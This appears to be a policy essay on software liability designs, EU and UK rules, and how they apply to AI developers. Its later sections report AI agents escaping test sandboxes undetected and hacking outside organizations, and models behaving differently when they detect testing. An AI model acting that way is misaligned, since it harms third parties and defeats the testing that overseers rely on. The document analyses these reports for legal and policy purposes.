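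Musser also objects to limiting liability to security flaws, as most proposals do. The 2024 CrowdStrike outage caused losses of around $10 billion, but CrowdStrike wouldn't be liable under these proposals because no hacker was involved. The small Ukrainian company whose accounting software Russian-backed hackers used to spread the NotPetya malware in 2017 could be liable, although it almost certainly couldn't have stopped them. A vendor liable only for security flaws would also have reason to rush out patches for minor vulnerabilities, even if the patches broke customers' systems.

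The designs so far mostly leave open how to treat the volunteers who write open-source code. *Design questions in the software liability debate* (Hamin, Brackett and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 123 articles, and according to Choi none of them endorsed making open-source developers liable. Choi disagrees, and he considers it impractical to expect vendors to inspect everything they use. One audit found open-source code in 96 percent of the commercial codebases examined, while another study found that only 11 percent of open-source projects were actively maintained.

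Choi compares donated code to donated food and blood. Under traditional common law, a person who gives away tainted food gets no special protection for being charitable. Legislatures later created limited safe harbors for donors. Choi would treat donated code the same way, so volunteers would face tort liability with some protection.

XZ Utils, a compression tool found on hundreds of millions of computers, shows both the need for this and its risk. One volunteer maintained it, and nobody paid for the care that such an important tool needed. Starting in 2021, attackers using false names won his trust and pressed him to hand over control. In 2024 they planted a backdoor, which another volunteer noticed by chance before it spread widely. But the maintainer was already exhausted, and if he had also faced lawsuits, he might well have quit and left no one to look after the tool. That risk would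 depend on how generous Choi's safe harbors were.

### One vendor with three flaws

A hypothetical vendor licenses scheduling software to 200 hospitals. It follows the SSDF and keeps thorough records. Hackers exploit three flaws in separate attacks, and each time hospitals lose money and patients' data leaks.

- **A hard-coded password.** Every copy has the same support password, which customers can't change. Managers approved it to make support calls easier and recorded the risk as low.
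- **A logic error.** The software checks a user's permission to open a patient's record, but not to restore an archived one. Careful testing missed this.
- **An open-source bug.** A library written by volunteers, which the software uses to read images, contains a buffer overflow. The vendor had tested the library, and nobody knew about the bug.

The table shows who would probably bear the hospitals' losses, assuming that Congress has removed the economic loss rule and the vendor's disclaimer wherever a design requires it.

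| Design | Hard-coded password | Logic error | Open-source bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leiserson's practices shield | Hospitals, unless the practices forbid it | Hospitals | Hospitals |
| Leiserson's known-flaw rule | Vendor | Hospitals | Hospitals |
| Dempsey | Vendor | Hospitals | Vendor, if the floor covers buffer overflows |
| Sharma and Zipursky | Vendor | Probably vendor | Probably vendor |
| Lipner | Hospitals | Hospitals | Hospitals |
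| Musser | Vendor | Hospitals | Hospitals |
| Choi | Not covered | Not covered | Possibly the volunteers |

The password is the easiest case. MITRE's *2010 CWE/SANS Top 25* already called the problem "trivial but very important" and noted its "catastrophic consequences". The managers wrote down the risk and did nothing about it, so a safe harbor that protected this vendor would be the $200,000 paperwork version. Lipner's plan would also leave the hospitals with the loss, although the vendor could face an audit if it sold to the government.

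Dempsey's approach differs from Sharma and Zipursky's on the logic error. Adding the missing check would take a few lines of code, so a court examining only the product could easily conclude that a reasonable alternative design existed. But the main expense was finding where the check was missing. Dempsey's shield accounts for that cost because it depends on how the vendor searched, as would a malpractice standard like Musser's. Courts applying Sharma and Zipursky's approach could include the cost of the search in the cost of the alternative design, but they would then be examining the vendor's process too.

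Dempsey's design treats the vendor more harshly for the open-source bug than for the logic error only because buffer overflows are a familiar type of mistake. Williams and Lipner object to this difference in treatment, since the vendor was equally careful both times. Choi's approach could let hospitals recover something from the volunteers, but probably not much, since few volunteers could pay for even one hospital's losses. Musser's limit would protect the volunteers entirely, because they have no contract with the hospitals.

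### Europe's rules and a British proposal

The European Union has gone further than the United States, but mostly through regulators. In March 2023 Leiserson cited the EU's planned Cyber Resilience Act as a starting point for international talks on aligning rules. The act became law in December 2024 and covers most hardware and software sold in the EU. Manufacturers must ship products with secure default settings and no known exploitable vulnerabilities, check the components they use, and provide security updates, usually for at least five years. Under the act's timetable, they had to start reporting actively exploited vulnerabilities on September 11, 2026, and most of the remaining duties apply from December 11, 2027. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5 percent of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher.

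The act contains something like a safe harbor. If a product meets official European standards, regulators presume that it complies with the requirements those standards cover. This gives vendors some certainty and protects them from regulators, but it does not protect them from customers' lawsuits. The act's fines do not compensate anyone, because it leaves compensation to other laws, chiefly the EU Product Liability Directive. Of the invented vendor's three flaws, the shared password would be the most dangerous, and a regulator could act on it before any hospital was attacked. None of the American lawsuit-based designs would allow that, because each requires a customer to have already suffered a loss.

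The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defense think tank, has proposed a smaller experiment for Britain. It would put limited vendor liability into government technology contracts from 2027, after a formal consultation on software liability legislation in 2026. Whittaker, in *RUSI paper calls for a more interventionist UK cyber strategy*, reports that RUSI concluded voluntary guidance and light regulation have not reduced the risk fast enough. Enforcement has also been weak. British regulators opened 232 investigations under the country's network security rules between 2021 and 2024 but imposed no formal sanctions.

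Starting with contracts avoids several of the problems that the American scholars debate. A government can refuse a disclaimer without a new law, and the economic loss rule would not bar its claim because it would be suing over a broken promise. The contract can state a cap, and with only one customer, there is no race to court. Only the government would benefit directly, and vendors would probably charge more. But their bids would show how much more, giving an estimate of the cost of liability that neither the software industry nor its critics have supplied so far.

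## What the approach implies for AI systems and their developers

Knake does not appear to have applied vendor liability to AI in public, but others have begun to. In July 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank he advises, held a webinar on AI and software flaws. On the panel, Bob Lord, an advocate of designing software to be secure from the start, asked how to move "the burden of staying safe" from operators back to manufacturers. The institute's account of the event, *Two Sandbox Escapes, One Coalition, and 622 Patches* (2026), adds that operators of AI models, not their developers, bear most of the cost of fixing vulnerabilities. Nick Leiserson, the institute's head of policy, who had worked on the liability proposal at ONCD, was also a panelist.

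AI makes flaws in ordinary software easier to find, which affects how careful a vendor has to be. AI developers also sell products that can cause harm, so the same duty of care might apply to them.

### Cheap searches and the standard of care

When hackers exploit a flaw nobody had noticed, a negligence case depends on how hard the vendor should have looked for it. Finding such flaws used to require scarce experts, but that is changing quickly. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, tested OpenAI's models on a simulated company network that had passed a security design review and had no deliberately planted way in (*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts without human help. Its fastest run took a little over five hours and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?*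 (2026). Earlier in the year, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the institute's previous test network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, the institute reported.

The December test was easier than a real attack. The institute had switched off the model's safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The lack of defenders matters less for a vendor's standard of care, since a vendor searching its own code has nobody to evade. But the test involved breaking into a network, which is a different job from finding flaws in a product before release.

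Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* includes a test suite that uses real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63 percent of the easy challenges, 30 percent of the medium ones and 39 percent of the hard ones, compared with 14, 15 and 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved a challenge in the top category. Micah Steffenson of Idaho National Laboratory cites Anthropic's disclosure that Mythos Preview had found thousands of severe vulnerabilities across every major operating system and web browser.

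Suppose a flaw would cost customers $1 million, and an expert review costing $400,000 has a 30 percent chance of finding it. The review would prevent $300,000 of expected losses, so a court could excuse a vendor for skipping it. If a model can do the same search for $5,000, the vendor loses that excuse. But if the model also reports 500 other possible flaws, and each costs $1,000 in engineering time to check, the total comes to $505,000, and the search is worthwhile only if enough of those reports are real and serious.

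Aspen Digital finds that new models have made vulnerabilities faster to find but not faster to fix. One of Microsoft's monthly releases covered a record 622 vulnerabilities. Lisa Olson of Microsoft told the July webinar that the public catalog of vulnerabilities might grow to 5 million entries this year if it included everything the leading models find. Lord answered that some defenders are starting to use AI to fix everything instead of ranking what to fix first. If that works, vendors will find it much harder to argue that they could not keep up.

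Cheap AI searches for flaws could change who pays for the missing permission check that careful testing overlooked in the hypothetical hospital software. A court might decide that careful testing now includes running a good model over the code. If the court ordered the vendor to hand over its source code, the hospitals' expert could run the search and show the result. The expert would have to use a model that was available before the software's release, since a later, better one could make almost any flaw look obvious.

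AI also strengthens the objection to limiting liability to known flaws, because a single AI scan could turn hundreds of unknown flaws into known ones overnight.

Customers may also have less time to install patches. Aitel and Geer (2025), in *AI and Secure Code Generation*, warn that attackers can use AI to work backwards from a patch to the flaw it fixes. This strengthens the case for making vendors prevent flaws before release, or at least deliver updates automatically.

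Older precautions remain just as important. Geller (2026), in *Don't let AI distract from cybersecurity basics, officials and executives warn*, reported that government and industry leaders said in September 2026 that simple attacks remained far more consequential than anything AI was doing. The December test came later, but it measured a model's capabilities rather than the methods criminals mostly use. A vendor that ships a default password is still careless by any standard, and a court can recognize that without an AI model.

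LWN's *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* passes on a warning that open-source projects, which have spent 18 months complaining about worthless AI-generated reports, may soon face a steady stream of accurate ones. A vendor can hire people to handle them, but an unpaid maintainer like the one behind XZ Utils cannot.

### Code that no person wrote

AI was already writing a quarter of Google's new code at the end of 2024, according to Aitel and Geer. When such code contains a flaw, it may be hard to tell whether the mistake came from the tool, the engineer who instructed it or the reviewer. This matters less for a customer's claim, because the vendor chose the tool and sold the product and can be held liable for the code, as Buick was for the wheel.

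The difficult part is deciding what care the vendor owed. *When the Vibes Are Off* (Kemper 2025) examines "vibe coding", in which people describe the program they want and accept what the AI writes without reading it. One danger is that coding tools sometimes refer to packages that do not exist and repeat the same invented names. An attacker can publish malware under one of those names and wait for a tool to include it. A vendor can avoid this by checking each package before using it, so shipping one unchecked looks like ordinary carelessness.

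Kemper's conclusion that only manual review can make software secure was reasonable in September 2025, but it is too strong now that models find flaws that people have missed in real systems. A careful vendor may soon need review by both people and models. Trade guidance could help a court decide what is customary. OpenSSF (2025), an open-source security group, has published a guide to writing standing instructions for coding assistants so that they take security into account. Ignoring such guidance might count against a vendor, though following it would not prove that the resulting code was safe.

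AI-written code is a bigger problem for the safe harbor. Aitel and Geer point out that frameworks such as the SSDF are designed for predictable human coders and clear accountability. Kemper adds that a coding tool can also write the technical documentation and the risk assessment, and these documents may look right without describing anything the company did. The paperwork that cost a vendor $200,000 in the earlier example might cost almost nothing. Aitel and Geer suggest keeping records of the models, prompts and datasets behind each piece of code. Tests that an outsider can repeat would be even better, because a vendor cannot pass them with a convincing description.

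### How far an AI developer resembles a software vendor

Two disclosures in July 2026 provide an unusually clear case for holding developers liable. OpenAI announced that an experimental agent had escaped its sandbox, an isolated test environment, and targeted Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nine days later, Anthropic revealed that three versions of Claude had escaped their test environments undetected and hacked into other organizations. Jason Kikta, a panelist on the webinar, called this a "human negligence problem at its heart", because the models' instructions wrongly described the test environment as closed.

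The developers were the least-cost avoiders here because they could have checked the network connection, while the victims did not know that a test was under way. The developers also could not raise the common defense that an outside criminal caused the harm, because none was involved. The economic loss rule could still defeat a claim for cleanup costs, and Musser's proposal to limit suits to people with something close to a contract might exclude these victims.

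Responsibility is more divided when another company deploys the model. The developer can train the model to resist malicious instructions hidden in an email, but the company using it decides whether the model may delete records or send money. Either company could be the one able to prevent a given accident at lower cost.

If a criminal uses an AI model to attack someone, the victim may never learn that AI was involved. According to a 2026 Lawfare article, the US government has no systematic way to tell whether an attack resulted from new AI capabilities or conventional methods. Even with proof, the victim would face courts' reluctance to hold one party liable for another's crime. A developer that has measured its model's hacking ability knows more about the danger of misuse than a fertilizer maker does, but its knowledge is less specific than that of a landlord who knows of particular assaults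 in the building.

Dempsey's floor needs an agreed list of mistakes that vendors can avoid. *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities* (Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues, 2026) makes a start by identifying 31 classes of AI vulnerability. Most differ fundamentally from ordinary software flaws and often arise from the training data or the way a model learns. A developer can remove a default password but may not know how to remove a tendency that emerged in training. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, warns that AI systems can misbehave badly even when nobody is attacking them. A workable floor for AI would therefore probably cover developers' practices, such as testing a hacking agent on a network connected to the internet, more than their models' behavior.

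A developer that runs an AI model on its own servers can update it for everyone at once, which largely removes the problem of customers who never install patches. But fixing the model can be harder than fixing ordinary software, because retraining usually makes bad behavior rarer without ending it. OpenAI reports that in its tests of attempts to get around safeguards, its Astra model refuses 91.5 percent of forbidden cyber requests, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. A court would have to decide what failure rate is reasonable, a question that seldom arises with an ordinary software flaw such as a missing permission check.

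Developers cannot recall open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run. In 2025 these models trailed the best closed ones in cyber ability by 6 to 10 months. The AI Security Institute later found a narrower gap, but warned that this finding might not hold for more recent advances such as Mythos Preview. For open-source code, the 2023 strategy proposed holding the seller of the finished product liable, but this does not work when a criminal downloads a model directly.

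The reasons for protecting unpaid volunteers from liability also apply poorly to large companies that release open weights. Microsoft and IBM helped found an open-source AI coalition that Nvidia started in July. But making such companies liable would have a drawback for defenders. When Hugging Face investigated the OpenAI agent's attack, safeguards on commercial models blocked the investigation, so the company had to run open-weight models on its own machines.

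If a safe harbor required only that a model pass safety tests before release, a developer could earn immunity with a model that behaves well only in tests, since models sometimes behave differently when they can tell they are being tested. Telling a model about the test may hide what it can do, while concealing the test may be dangerous if the environment is not really closed. Leiserson said at the webinar that this tradeoff should be "ringing alarm bells to policymakers". Isolated test networks, activity logs and prompt reporting of escapes would be safer conditions to start with, because an auditor can check them without trusting the model.

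### Rulings and proposed laws

So far, courts have gone furthest in holding companies liable for what their AI systems tell people. In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries and rejected the defense that users can check the answers themselves. Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, quotes the court's reasoning that the summaries are "above all an expression of Google’s business activities". Two years earlier, Air Canada lost a similar argument about a discount its chatbot had promised. Schneier concludes that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them.

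Schneier estimates that Google could be producing 16,000 wrong summaries every second, based on an error rate of about 10 percent and 5 trillion searches a year. This assumes that every search produces a summary, so the true number is probably lower, and most errors harm nobody. Google both built and deployed the system, so the ruling offers little guidance on developers whose models other companies deploy, and it doesn't address security flaws.

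*Garcia v. Character Technologies* concerns design and is closer to products liability. The mother of a Florida boy who killed himself sued the company behind Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of the claims to proceed and treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas in its messages. The defendants agreed to settle in January 2026, so the ruling has limited weight as precedent. The case also involved a death rather than a purely financial loss.

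The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue when they cause harm. Sharma and Zipursky want something close to this for all software. But a customer's rights under the Act could depend, oddly, on whether the faulty part of a program was AI or ordinary code.

The revised EU Product Liability Directive avoids that boundary by covering software in general, including AI. Member states must put it into national law by December 9, 2026. An injured person will have to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The directive compensates individuals for injury, damaged property and the loss of personal data, but not businesses for lost income. A patient injured by faulty hospital software could claim compensation, but the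 hospital could not recover the cost of closing for a week. The directive also exempts open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

The White House has shown little interest in anything similar. *National cyber director* (Starks, 2026) reported in October that Sean Cairncross, then the head of ONCD, had warned against overregulating AI. Cairncross has since left, and Kirsten Davies is his intended successor (Starks, 2026, *Kirsten Davies to become national cyber director nominee*).

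### Strict liability or contracts

Some scholars would go beyond the 2023 strategy and hold AI developers liable even when they have taken reasonable care. In November 2026, Deven Desai argued for this standard in *‘Strict liability’*, saying it would shift risk from the public to the companies seeking to profit. Courts could apply it by treating AI as abnormally dangerous, like explosives. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, also favors strict liability, because current law requires victims to prove negligence, which is very difficult when nobody has agreed on what careful AI development looks like.

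American courts' response to mass production offers a precedent. According to Lawfare, Justice Roger Traynor observed that manufacturing had become secretive and hard for the public to understand, and courts came to hold manufacturers liable even if they had taken care. AI training is at least as hard for an outsider to examine. The comparison with explosives is more limited, because courts usually reserve the rule for explosives for uncommon activities that remain dangerous however carefully they are done. That may describe testing an autonomous hacking agent, but it hardly describes a chatbot that drafts letters.

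Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, doubts that tort law would work well for AI. Ball compares it to a casino in which a few plaintiffs win large sums, and expects any limits on liability to erode as courts reinterpret them. But Ball does not defend the status quo for AI, because judges could impose strict liability without any new law, which makes doing nothing the riskiest course for developers. For traditional software, Ball would keep the existing protection from liability, the opposite of what the 2023 strategy proposed.

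Ball considers two compromises. Developers could accept a central regulator in return for immunity or firm limits on liability, or they could earn a safe harbor by following industry best practices. The second option resembles the 2023 strategy and would let a start-up depart from those practices and rely on insurance. Ball is more drawn to a third idea, in which AI systems negotiate a contract for each commercial use. A florist might get generous cover and a hospital much less, and the developer would get protection from tort claims.

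This would give business customers more than today's disclaimers do, but the case for it is much weaker for bystanders. A reader replying to the essay objected that a bystander has never agreed to any contract and that the developer can prevent the harm more easily. Ball's contracts could include payments to bystanders, but they would have no say in the amount. Unless lawmakers set adequate minimum payments, the shield would leave bystanders worse off than ordinary negligence law would.

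Ball also doubts that liability does much to prevent catastrophes, because managers tend not to think about such extreme costs. Even a manager who calculated them would spend too little on prevention, because a company cannot pay more than it has. If a company worth $100 billion runs a 1 percent risk of causing $1 trillion of harm, the expected harm is $10 billion, but the company's own expected loss is only $1 billion. Strict liability does not remove this difference. Weil would make punitive damages more widely available, which could help if courts imposed them after smaller accidents that gave warning of a larger one.

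For the worst risks, Ball suggests collective insurance like the nuclear industry's, or technical standards written to address them. Insurers would first need a way to set premiums, and Ball concedes that nobody has good quantitative models of catastrophic AI risk. This problem was milder for the data-breach insurance Knake proposed in 2019, because breaches happen often enough for insurers to learn from them.
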